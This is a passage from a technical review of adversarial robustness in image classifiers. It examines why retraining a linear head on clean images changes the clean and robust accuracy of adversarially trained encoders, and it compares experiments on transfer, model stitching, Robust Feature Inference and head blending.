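leaving out constants. They call the second part a dense mixture. It builds up because gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label at each step, even if it is of no use in the finished network.

If there are 10,000 patterns and an image contains about 27 of them, the mixture gives each of the other patterns a weight of 0.0027. An image of length 1 contains so few patterns that the mixture changes the unit's response by only about 0.003. A perturbation of the same length spread over all the patterns changes it by about 0.27, a hundred times as much. The mixture therefore does serious harm only when the image is attacked. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training makes such a network robust while changing only a tiny share of its weights.

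Adversarial training may not remove the mixtures completely. They note that a network can withstand a weak attack with some of the mixtures still in place. Against a strong attack, the mixtures must stop affecting the predictions, but they may remain in the weights. Mixtures in several units could cancel in the final score, and a new head with different weights would undo that cancellation.

That would explain why a new head loses robustness, but it doesn't easily explain why clean accuracy rises, because in this model the mixtures contribute almost nothing on clean images. A new head might add up many small mixtures, since they share a direction that correlates with the label. But Allen-Zhu and Li show that this direction cannot classify noisy images well. They also expect that networks adversarially trained from random weights, as is usual, do not learn the mixtures in the first place.

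If the encoder keeps these features because adversarial training removes them incompletely, training with a stronger attack at the same radius should remove more of them. One could test this by training several networks with 1, 7 and 50 steps of PGD, then retraining each network's linear head on clean data. The explanation would fail if retraining the head had the same effect as the attack got stronger.

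### Memorised attacks

The unused features could also arise late in training. Adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. This typically begins when the experimenter lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, explain robust overfitting as a game between the attacker and the training procedure.

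Suppose the attacker adds non-robust dog features to a training image of a cat. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit many such images, and it stays in balance with the attacker. At a lower rate, it can memorise them, and it learns to treat those dog features as evidence for a cat. This association is false outside the training set, so the non-robust features in a test image of a dog can push the prediction towards cat, which makes the attacker's job easier.

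Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. These versions classified most of the images correctly if the learning rate had dropped, but fewer than 25% if it hadn't. The explanation also predicts that if attacks on training images often made the network mistake cats for dogs, attacks on test images should later make it mistake dogs for cats more often. The researchers found this correlation, and it grew stronger after the learning rate dropped.

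In this account, the network uses the features, but for the wrong class, so they are not the unused information. The encoder must still detect them before it can memorise them, so a head trained on clean images could assign the dog feature to dogs again, which would raise clean accuracy. Carletti and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten every 50 epochs, so their CIFAR networks had the conditions for robust overfitting.

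One pattern counts against this as the main cause. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting is worst at an l∞ training radius of about 10/255 and weakens beyond that. If an l2 change is spread evenly over a CIFAR image, this corresponds to a radius of about 2.2. The gain in clean accuracy from a new head keeps growing up to a radius of 4, especially on CIFAR-100. (The comparison between the two kinds of radius is crude.)

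A direct test would be to save the encoder just before and well after the first drop in the learning rate, then train a clean head on each. If memorisation explains the gain, the gain should be small before the drop and larger after it. If the full gain were already present before the drop, memorisation would not be needed to explain it.

### Robust and non-robust signals in the same units

An encoder may be unable to drop a non-robust feature without damaging a robust one. Suppose that r is a robust signal, n is a non-robust one, and two coordinates of z contain both:

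z_1 = r + n and z_2 = r − n.

Suppose the encoder's two coordinates are r + n and r − n, where r is a robust feature and n is a non-robust one. A head with weights (1, 1) computes 2r, which is perfectly robust. It uses both coordinates, but n cancels, so the direction that encodes n goes unused. A head with weights (1.5, 0.5) computes 2r + n, which may be more accurate on clean images and less robust.

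The original head sends no gradient to n, so training doesn't remove it. Weight decay might, unless the filters that produce n also produce a feature the head uses. A filter for edges could respond to the outline of a ship, which survives an attack, and to faint texture, which doesn't. Training keeps strengthening the filter because the head uses the outline, so the texture signal remains too.

Crawford and colleagues found evidence for this kind of entanglement in what Ilyas and colleagues called a robust data set. Each image in it is reconstructed from a training image's feature vector in an adversarially trained network, starting from an unrelated image, and keeps the training image's label. If the images contained only robust features, ordinary training on them should produce a robust network. It partly did at an l∞ limit of 3/255, where the resulting network had 42.2% robust accuracy,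 compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

They then tested whether the successful attacks exploited quirks of the attacked network or features that other networks share. For each attack, they measured how much it changed the average prediction of four networks trained in the same way from different random seeds, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack hardly changed the average prediction, and a score near 1 means it changed the prediction about as much as switching to an image of the other class would. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the networks trained on robust images scored below 0.1. Most attacks changed shared, predictive features, so non-robust features had returned even though the training images were meant to exclude them.

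Crawford and colleagues infer that robust features contain non-robust ones, and that ordinary training on the images recovers them. The retraining effect suggests that the procedure for making these supposedly robust images may instead copy non-robust features into them directly. The procedure matches the whole feature vector z, including directions that the robust network's head ignores, and those directions may carry non-robust features. Matching only the logits Wz would avoid this, although the logits may determine too little of the image to make a good training set. Under both explanations, the robust encoder would contain non-robust information, but only Crawford and colleagues' explanation requires robust and non-robust features to be inseparable.

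To test whether the features behind the new head's gain are entangled with the robust features, one could find the directions of z that produce the gain and briefly train the encoder to remove them, while penalising any change in the original head's scores. If the directions disappeared and the original head kept its robust accuracy, the encoder did not need them for its robust features.

### Reweighting without a neglected feature

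The original head may already use all of the encoder's features. A new head could still raise clean accuracy just by reweighting them. This would largely explain why the encoder has these features, because any feature with a nonzero weight receives a gradient during training.

The two-feature model shows that this can happen. At an attack size of 0.5, both heads use both features, but the clean head gives the second one relatively more weight and gains 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Small changes across 512 features could add up to a much larger gain. In the earlier example with an l2 attack, however, the second feature had a nonzero robust weight but so little influence that it was effectively ignored. In real heads, ignoring a feature and giving it too little weight probably differ only in degree.

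One can still measure how far reweighting goes. Let the new head have the form

V = W · diag(s_1, …, s_512),

so that training can only multiply each coordinate's original weights by a positive factor s_j. A cap on the factors, say at 3, would stop the head from reviving features that had almost no weight. If this restricted head recovered most of the gain, reweighting would be enough. If it recovered little, the full head must be using coordinates in new ways, for example by counting one as evidence for a class it previously counted against.

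The test proposed earlier, which trains a linear layer on the ten original scores, is stricter. The two tests can disagree, as in the example with r and n. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) only rescales coordinates the head already uses, so it would count as reweighting under the other test. But no layer that receives only 2r can recover n, so the stricter test would detect a neglected direction.

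### Fewer distinct feature maps

Carletti and colleagues also found signs that robust networks have lower effective capacity than ordinary ones, which seems hard to reconcile with an encoder that has predictive features its head doesn't use. They measured two properties of feature maps, the grids of numbers that each filter produces as it slides across an image.

The first was density. They called a map densely active if at least 95% of its values were above a threshold, and counted the maps that were densely active for every image in the data set. Robust networks had more of these than ordinary networks, and in most cases the number grew with the training radius. The networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU does nothing to a map whose values are always positive, so that part of the network can compute only simpler functions.

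The second property was redundancy. Maps with a cosine similarity above 0.95 have nearly the same pattern up to scale, so they were grouped, and the number of groups gives the effective number of filters. More robust networks had more redundant maps, most clearly among the larger networks.

Carletti and colleagues think this loss of capacity pushes robust networks towards simple features such as colour. When they replaced every CIFAR-10 test image with a single patch of its average colour, an ordinary network scored 8.00%, slightly below chance, and the robust networks scored between 15.57% and 17.57%. This shows that robust networks get more from colour alone, but not that reduced capacity is the reason. Another possible reason is that colour is hard to attack, since a noticeable change to an image's average colour takes a large perturbation.

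Adversarial training can reduce the encoder's capacity and still leave it with more information than the original head uses, because the head needs so few directions. A ResNet-18 averages each of its last 512 maps to get the 512 coordinates of z. Even if those coordinates formed only a hundred distinct groups, z would still vary in about a hundred directions, while at most nine directions affect the prediction.

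Redundancy might even hide some of that information. If two maps of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the difference between them is 32% as long as either map. In the example with r and n, the two coordinates are near-duplicates when n is small, and their difference is exactly the non-robust signal. A head that adds them gets a stable score, while a head that subtracts one from the other recovers n. This doesn't require a separate set of non-robust units. Whether real near-duplicates differ in ways that predict the label is an open question. Training a linear probe on the differences alone could answer it.

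### Tests on frozen robust encoders

Carletti and colleagues proposed the early-training explanation without testing it. The experiments on purification, memorisation and entanglement addressed other questions: how adversarial training makes networks robust, why robustness falls late in training, and why supposedly robust images produce fragile networks. They support the mechanisms but don't show how much each contributes to the retraining effect. The reweighting explanation is the easiest to test because the test needs only a trained network and a few restricted heads.

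Allen-Zhu and Li came closest to the retraining experiment. They adversarially trained a ResNet-34, froze its layers up to a chosen point, reset the later ones to random weights and trained those on clean images. Robust accuracy fell from over 42% to 0%. Their attack had an l2 limit of 1, and they added some random noise during training. At the same limit, Carletti and colleagues' network with a new linear head still had a robust accuracy of about 47%.

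The networks and attacks differ, but the gap is so large that the number of retrained layers probably matters. Nonlinear layers can build new non-robust features from robust ones, as the theory of dense mixtures predicts for clean training. A linear head can only take weighted sums of the features it receives, so retraining it indicates much better what the encoder already contained.

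## When a head trained on clean images keeps the encoder's robustness

In 2019, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* reported that retraining the last layers of a robust network on clean images did not reduce its robustness, whereas Carletti and colleagues later measured large losses. The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the 2019 encoders were trained against a weaker attack than the encoders that lost the most robustness. Whether robustness carries over to a completely new task is much harder to predict.

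### Retraining a robust network from the end

The 2019 experiment used two Wide-ResNets, ResNets with many more features per layer. Both were trained on adversarial examples with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network had 87.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.84% under the PGD-20 attack, and the CIFAR-100 network had 59.87% and 22.76%.

The experimenters divided each network into 17 blocks. They gave the last block new random weights and trained it on clean images for 20,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.001, while the rest of the network stayed frozen. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on until they had retrained all 17. After each run, they measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at 8/255.

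The researchers found that retraining only the head and the last batch normalisation block raised robust accuracy slightly, but that robust accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features, and that a new classifier on top of those features inherits it.

However, they plotted only robust accuracy. Without the clean accuracy of the retrained networks, one can't tell whether the new heads use any information that the old heads didn't. A new head that ends up close to the old one would keep the network robust without improving its clean accuracy.

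Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this is roughly what happened. The experimenters continued training the robust networks on clean images, first updating only the head and then the encoder too. To keep the features close to the original ones, f₀(x), they minimised

L(W f(x), y) + λ·‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖.

With the strongest penalty they tried on CIFAR-100, λ = 0.01, clean accuracy was 59.87%, exactly what it had been before. Robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 24.10% under PGD-20, but fell from 23.16% to 22.96% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares scores directly and so avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy. With weaker penalties, clean accuracy rose by at most 1.8 points. If clean training gained so little even when the encoder could change, a new head alone probably gained little too. (These runs left out the usual random cropping and flipping of training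 images, which may have held clean accuracy down.)

### Comparing the two experiments

| | 2019 experiment | 2022 experiment on CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-18 |
| Training attack | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 to 4 |
| Retrained part | Head and last batch normalisation block | Head |
| Length of retraining | 20,000 iterations | 15 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Not stated |
| Test attack | PGD-20 at 8/255 | PGD-20 at the training radius |
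| Change in robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Slight increase | −1.1 to −14.1 points |

The two kinds of attack limit are hard to compare. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255 gives an l2 size of

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

The l∞ limit allows changes with an l2 size of at most 1.74, which is close to ε_tr = 2, where Carletti and colleagues' new head lost 13 points of robust accuracy. But an attacker with an l2 limit of 1.74 could make every change that the l∞ attacker can, and many others, such as switching three values from 0 to 1. Training at ε_tr = 2 therefore defends against a much larger set of attacks than the l∞ limit allows.

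The effect on a single feature shows why no fixed conversion exists. Let g be the gradient of the feature with respect to the image. For small changes, an l∞ attack of size ε can shift the feature by ε·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. An l2 attack of size r can shift it by r·‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The two shifts are equal when

r = ε·‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂.

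If the feature depends equally on all 3,072 values, an l∞ limit of 8/255 is equivalent to an l2 limit of 1.74. If it depends equally on only a tenth of them, the equivalent l2 limit is 0.55.

Clean accuracy offers a rough way to match the radii. A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had 85.35% clean accuracy in Pan and Yao's benchmark, between that of Carletti and colleagues' networks for ε_tr = 0.5 and ε_tr = 1. With new heads, those two networks lost only 1.1 and 4.7 points of robust accuracy. The conflict is therefore between a slight increase and a small loss rather than a loss of 13 points.

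Stopping the head's training early could account for some of what remains, because it can keep robustness that further training would remove. In the earlier example, the second feature's mean and standard deviation are a tenth of the first's. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on clean data changes each weight in proportion to its feature's mean, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.1. That head has 84.4% clean accuracy and 69.1% under the example's l2 attack, almost the same as the best robust head. With enough further training, the ratio approaches the best clean ratio of 1 to 10, which leaves only 1.4% accuracy under attack.

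The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is a crude measure of how far gradient descent can go, and it is 20 for the 2019 heads. If Carletti and colleagues kept their usual batch size of 128, their 15 epochs amount to about 5,900 steps, so any learning rate above 0.0034 would have taken their heads further, assuming the same momentum. They trained their full networks with an initial rate of 0.1. But the 2019 experiment also retrained batch normalisation, which reduces the effect of limited training by evening out the spread of individual features, though combinations of features can still differ greatly in spread.

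The remaining differences look less important. On ImageNet, Carletti and colleagues' new heads lost about five points of robust accuracy at the largest radius in both small and large networks, so width alone probably doesn't protect robustness. Both experiments measured robustness with PGD-20, which can overestimate it for a head trained on clean images. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, a head with five hidden layers on an ordinary encoder was 6.61% robust under PGD-20 but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, the two attacks gave similar results for most of the paper's linear heads.

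No published experiment seems to vary these differences one at a time. The training radius is the most likely explanation, because Carletti and colleagues found almost no effect at small radii with the same architecture and procedure. Testing this would require training the same architecture at several l∞ and l2 radii, then retraining each head at several learning rates until the loss stops falling. Nern and colleagues trained a head on clean CIFAR-100 images, using a robust encoder trained on the same data set, and measured 67.3% clean and 46.8% robust accuracy. They list no accuracy for the original head, so their results don't show how much retraining changed it.

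The encoder's training evidently matters as well as the size of the attack. *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, on an encoder trained partly by comparing altered copies of images, a clean-trained linear head did better at 8/255 than one trained on attacked images. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's clean-trained head on a SimCLR encoder had only 1.97% robust accuracy at the same limit.

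### New tasks

If a new head can keep the encoder's robustness on the old task, it might also do so on a new one. This would be useful because training a linear head on clean images takes far less computation than adversarial training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* tested this on several pairs of data sets. The l∞ limit was 5/255 for the ImageNet encoders and 8/255 for the others. All figures are percentages.

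| Encoder's training data | New head's data | Clean, ordinary encoder | Clean, robust encoder | PGD-20, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66 | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | The same half | 80.20 | 64.96 | 25.16 |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | The other half | 71.44 | 58.48 | 15.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.49 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
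| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.84 | 68.88 | 15.21 |

With the ordinary encoders, accuracy under attack never exceeded 0.05%. The heads trained on clean images in both cases, so the robustness in the last column comes from the robust encoders.

The experiment with two halves of CIFAR-100 shows most clearly how changing the task reduces accuracy. The experimenters split the hundred classes at random, so both tasks have fifty classes and the same kind of image. In relative terms, clean accuracy was 10% lower and robust accuracy 37% lower for the classes the encoder hadn't seen. Training had made the features that distinguish the encoder's own classes robust, but a new task can depend on other features.

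Full adversarial training on the new task still gave much more robustness when there was plenty of data. The same architecture reached 53.11% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, about twice the accuracy of the clean-trained heads on the ImageNet encoder. But with very few images per class, the clean-trained head was better on both clean and attacked images.

Letting the encoder change slightly worked better than freezing it completely. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, with the same penalty as before and λ = 0.005, raised clean accuracy from 72.05% to 79.35%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 17.6%. So small changes to the encoder made available some information that a linear head on the frozen features hadn't used. With almost no penalty, clean accuracy reached 89.07%, but robust accuracy was only 0.61%.

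### Predicting whether robustness will transfer

Nern and colleagues proposed a way to estimate, before training a head, how well robustness will carry over. Their adversarial sensitivity score is the encoder's part of their bound on the adversarial loss:

S = the average over images of the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over all permitted δ.

To compute the score, one runs PGD on the encoder, maximising how far the feature vector moves rather than the classification loss. This requires images from the new task but no labels. If the score is about as low on the new images as on the encoder's training data, robustness should transfer.

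The experiments tested two robust Wide-ResNet encoders with heads trained on clean images. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery, such as forests and streets). The attacks had an l∞ limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

| Encoder's training data | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
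|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |
| | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

On their own training data, the two encoders scored 1.0 and 1.27. The ImageNet encoder kept nearly all its robustness on Intel Image's scenery photographs, which resemble ImageNet pictures, and lost most or all of it on the two sets of small images. Clean accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-10 as on Intel Image, so it did not predict the loss.

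Much of the collapse on CIFAR-10 came from enlarging the images. Nern and colleagues scaled them from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, which turns each original pixel into a uniform block and gives the attacker 64 values to change for every original one. When they scaled the images to 128 by 128 instead, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%, but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. At 64 by 64, clean accuracy was 64% and robust accuracy was 48%. The 0% on Fashion-MNIST may have a similar cause, so neither result is strong evidence of how clean-trained heads behave in general.

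The score is useful as a warning but doesn't predict robust accuracy closely. Going from 256 to 128 pixels lowered it by only a fifth, from 15.7 to 12.7, while robust accuracy more than tripled. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the score for Fashion-MNIST is twice that for CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST head kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. The match is loose partly because the score, like Nern and colleagues' condition for single images, doesn't account for the direction in which the features move. Scores also can't be compared across encoders, because they depend on the scale of the features.

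A high score may also be a sign that the encoder should change. Training the whole ImageNet network on clean CIFAR-10 images, instead of only a head, raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 0% to 63.5%. For the CIFAR-100 encoder, which had low scores, the same procedure lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%.

### Training only the late layers against attacks

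The reverse experiment keeps an ordinary encoder and trains the layers after it on attacked images. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided ResNets and older networks called VGGs into six modules, then retrained the modules either before or after a cut-off point. They retrained parts of ordinary networks on attacked images and parts of robust networks on clean ones.

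Adversarially training the early modules of an ordinary network made it robust, but adversarially training only the late ones didn't. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the benefit levelled off after about the first seven layers. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered for robustness, so the boundary between early and late layers depends on the data.

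To explain this, Siddiqui and Breuel compared the features of clean and attacked images in two-dimensional plots. In an ordinary network, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two groups largely overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, but the pattern fits the accuracy results. If an attack can change nearly all the features a head receives, no choice of weights will give a robust prediction.

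A head trained on clean images can keep much of a robust encoder's robustness, because the encoder limits how far an attacker can move the features. A head on an ordinary encoder lacks this protection, even when the head is trained robustly.

### Joining two networks with a linear map

Model stitching tests more precisely where in a network robustness depends on clean or adversarial training. It takes the front of one network and the end of another, freezes both, and trains a linear map with a constant term between them. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) did this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ limit of 8/255, and measured robustness with a faster version of AutoAttack.

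They first trained the map on clean images. Wherever they joined the front of a robust network to the end of an ordinary one, clean accuracy stayed within the range of the two original networks. The combined network stayed robust only when the join was in the last layers. Both this result and the 2019 retraining experiment indicate that layers trained on clean images can replace those near the output without destroying the encoder's robustness.

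Next, they joined a robust network to itself through one extra linear layer and trained only that layer, which has few weights, on clean images. Clean accuracy was higher than the original network's at almost every position of the layer, and robustness could fall considerably. Like the new head in Carletti and colleagues' experiment, the layer used information that the original network didn't, and here the training attack was the same as in the 2019 experiment.

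When Balogh and Jelasity also trained the inserted layer on attacked images, clean accuracy and robustness shifted much less. This is close to the control missing from Carletti and colleagues' experiment, and it suggests that training on clean images causes most of the shift. The small remaining shift may occur because ordinary adversarial training of the new layer partly undoes the effects of the special methods used to train these networks. Balogh and Jelasity let the batch normalisation statistics change during training, but in preliminary tests they found practically identical performance when they froze them. Changes in these statistics are therefore less likely to explain Carletti and colleagues' results.

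When the early layers came from an ordinary network and the later layers from a robust one, adversarially training the map between them failed except in the first few layers. Training on only attacked images made the combined network assign most images to a single class, which guarantees about 10% accuracy under any attack. When half the training images were clean, the network recovered its clean accuracy from the middle layers onwards but had almost no robustness.

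Balogh and Jelasity think the last layers are easy to exchange because images of the same class already form clusters in those layers, in both robust and ordinary networks. A linear map then only has to send each cluster to the right class. If they are right, this could also help explain why the training radius matters so much. Networks trained at large radii misclassify many clean images, so their clusters probably overlap more, and fragile features that separate the clusters would improve a clean-trained head's accuracy more. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring the clusters at different radii.

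### Robust vision encoders in larger models

Many systems attach a vision encoder to a language model to describe pictures or answer questions about them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested robust encoders in one such system, LLaVA. A projection layer converts the encoder's features into input for the language model. The projection layer and language model then train together while the encoder stays frozen.

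They compared CLIP, an ordinary encoder trained to match pictures with captions, with a robust encoder of the same size trained similarly on attacked pictures. For each encoder, they trained the rest of the system on either clean or attacked pictures. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions, which measure similarity to captions written by people, and average accuracy on questions. The attack is strong, with an l∞ limit of 8/255.

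| Encoder | Pictures used to train the rest | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Clean | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust | Attacked | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary | Clean | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

With the robust encoder, training the rest of the model on clean images kept most of the performance under attack that adversarial training achieved: 96% of the caption score and 86% of the accuracy on questions. Training the rest adversarially with the ordinary encoder made the clean results much worse and gave no robustness. Siddiqui and Breuel found the same for late layers in much smaller networks.

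These figures measure the combined effect of the projection and a seven-billion-parameter language model, so they don't show what a linear head contributes. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) attaches new classification heads to encoders tuned to resist attacks, but its system combines these with another encoder trained only on clean images, so its overall accuracy doesn't show the effect of any one head.

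Malik and colleagues came closer to a linear-head test when choosing their encoders. They froze each robust encoder and trained a linear map W from its features to those of ordinary CLIP, then classified pictures by comparing W f(x) with CLIP's features for the class names. Under PGD attacks limited to 1/255, two encoders trained on attacked pictures and captions from the web kept much more of their accuracy than encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet. The linear map had the same training objective each time, so the difference comes from the encoders. To measure the map's effect on robustness, one would have to train a second W on attacked pictures for the same encoder and compare the two.

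## Choosing latent features by how robust they are

Carletti and colleagues saw a possible use for the features that the original head leaves unused. If one could sort an encoder's features by robustness, the same encoder could serve tasks with different needs, and only the small heads would differ. A program that organises holiday photos could use every predictive feature, while a system likely to be attacked could use only the robust ones.

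The simplest alternative is to train another network at a smaller radius, which also raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. On CIFAR-10, Carletti and colleagues' ε_tr = 2 encoder has 72.23% clean accuracy with a clean-retrained head, while their ε_tr = 1 network has 80.14% with its original head. The retrained head therefore offers a better trade-off only if it is more robust. Their results don't show whether it is, because they attacked the first network at size 2 and the second at size 1. A fair test would attack both at the same size, preferably with AutoAttack.

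### Robust Feature Inference

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, proposed a way to remove the less robust directions from a head without any training. Their method, RFI, has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and compute the matrix C, the average of z·zᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors u_i of C, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and their eigenvalues λ_i. Each λ_i is the average of (u_i·z)², so it measures how strongly the features vary along u_i.
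3. For each class k and each direction, compute the score λ_i·(W_k·u_i)².
4. For each class, keep the K directions with the highest scores. Collect the directions kept for any class as the columns of a matrix U.
5. Replace the head W with W·U·Uᵀ, which removes everything outside the kept directions from each row.

Singh and colleagues usually set K to the number of classes. The new head is the same size as the old one, so predictions take no longer.

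A direction's score is its average squared contribution to the classifier's output for class k, computed without an attack. Singh and colleagues justify the score with a lower bound on robustness, which is the sum of the kept directions' scores minus a term for the attack. That term is the same whichever directions one keeps, because they assume that an attacker can move the features equally far in every direction. They also prove that the directions with the highest scores are the most informative. But a robust feature and a fragile one get the same score if they contribute equally.

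RFI can even lower robust accuracy in the two-feature model. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. For the best robust head, (1, 0), their scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Keeping only the first direction changes the head to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the same predictions as the best clean head, so robust accuracy falls from 75.8% to 63.8%.

RFI does better than this on real networks. The table shows its effect on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with K = 10 and a 40-step PGD attack at an l∞ limit of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. Interpolated training adds blends of clean images.

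| Training | Clean, original head | Clean, RFI | PGD, original head | PGD, RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.53 | 83.22 | 42.20 | 43.29 |
| Interpolated | 91.86 | 91.26 | 44.76 | 46.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.16 | 84.91 | 40.12 | 42.33 |
| TRADES | 81.22 | 80.68 | 51.93 | 53.50 |

RFI has the opposite effect to clean retraining, lowering clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points and raising robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2. The original heads evidently give some weight to directions that help slightly on clean images but that an attacker can exploit. For an ordinarily trained network, RFI lowers clean accuracy from 95.28% to 88.53% and raises robust accuracy only from 1.02% to 4.35%, so removing directions from the head can't replace a robust encoder.

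However, the PGD figures may be unreliable. Singh and colleagues also attacked the RFI version of the PGD-trained network and tested the original network on the resulting images. The original network's accuracy fell to 34.80%, compared with 42.20% under a direct attack, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

They also tested RFI with AutoAttack on eight CIFAR networks from RobustBench. For three of them, the reported accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than under one of its four component attacks, which can't be right if all the attacks used the same images. Among the other five, RFI raised robust accuracy by 1.50 points for one CIFAR-10 network, lowered it by 0.02 points for another, and raised it by 0.13 to 0.27 points for the three CIFAR-100 networks.

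Since RFI gives up clean accuracy for robustness, the natural alternative is to train at a slightly *larger* radius. Singh and colleagues don't compare the two, and increasing the radius might produce gains this small just as easily. RFI's advantage is that it works on a network that is already trained.

### Blending the two heads

One can also blend the original head W with the clean-retrained head V:

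(1 − t)·W + t·V, with t between 0 and 1.

In the two-feature model, blending amounts to choosing a weight between 0 and 1 for the second feature.

| Head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| (1, 0.25) | 88.7% | 73.6% |
| (1, 0.5) | 91.0% | 70.4% |
| (1, 0.75) | 91.9% | 67.0% |
| (1, 1) | 92.1% | 63.8% |

The head (1, 0.5) gains 6.9 of the 8.0 available points of clean accuracy and loses 5.4 of the 12.0 points of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy peaks at (1, 1) and changes little near its peak, so the last part of the move towards the clean head reduces robust accuracy and adds almost no clean accuracy.

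With real heads, one would have to bring the two heads' scores to a similar size before blending them, because multiplying V by ten makes it dominate the blend without changing any of its own predictions.

Training the head against a smaller attack, on the same frozen encoder, is at least as good as blending in this model. The best weights for an attack of size a maximise

(1 − a)·(mean score on clean images) + a·(mean score under an attack of size 1)

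for a given amount of noise. No other head can therefore have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy at size 1. The blend (1, 0.5) happens to be the best head for an attack of size 0.48, so it is also on this frontier.

With more features, a blend can do worse than a head trained against a weaker attack, because the blend gives some weight to every feature that the clean head uses, however fragile. Suppose we add a third feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 that an attacker can shift by 3. The halfway blend (1, 0.5, 0.5) has 94.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 37.2% under attack. A head trained against an attack one-fifth the size has 95.0% and 40.9%.

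This argument doesn't cover training the whole network at a smaller radius, which also changes the encoder. Carletti and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so their results include no blended heads to compare with their smaller-radius networks.

### Penalising large weights

Penalising large weights can also make a clean-trained head less sensitive to attacks. Nern and colleagues tested this on two robust encoders. They penalised the squared weights to shorten the longest row of the head's weight matrix, whose length appears in their bound. The loss gap is the cross-entropy under attack minus the cross-entropy on clean images.

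| Encoder's training data | New task | Longest row, no penalty | Longest row, penalty | Loss gap, no penalty | Loss gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| | Intel Image | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 2.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| | Intel Image | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

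The gap shrank in five of the six cases, but this doesn't show that the heads became more robust. In the first case in the table, the longest row of the head's weight matrix became 52% shorter while the gap shrank by only 38%, so smaller scores could explain the whole change. Nern and colleagues don't report accuracies for the penalised heads, so we also can't compare the penalty with using a smaller training radius.

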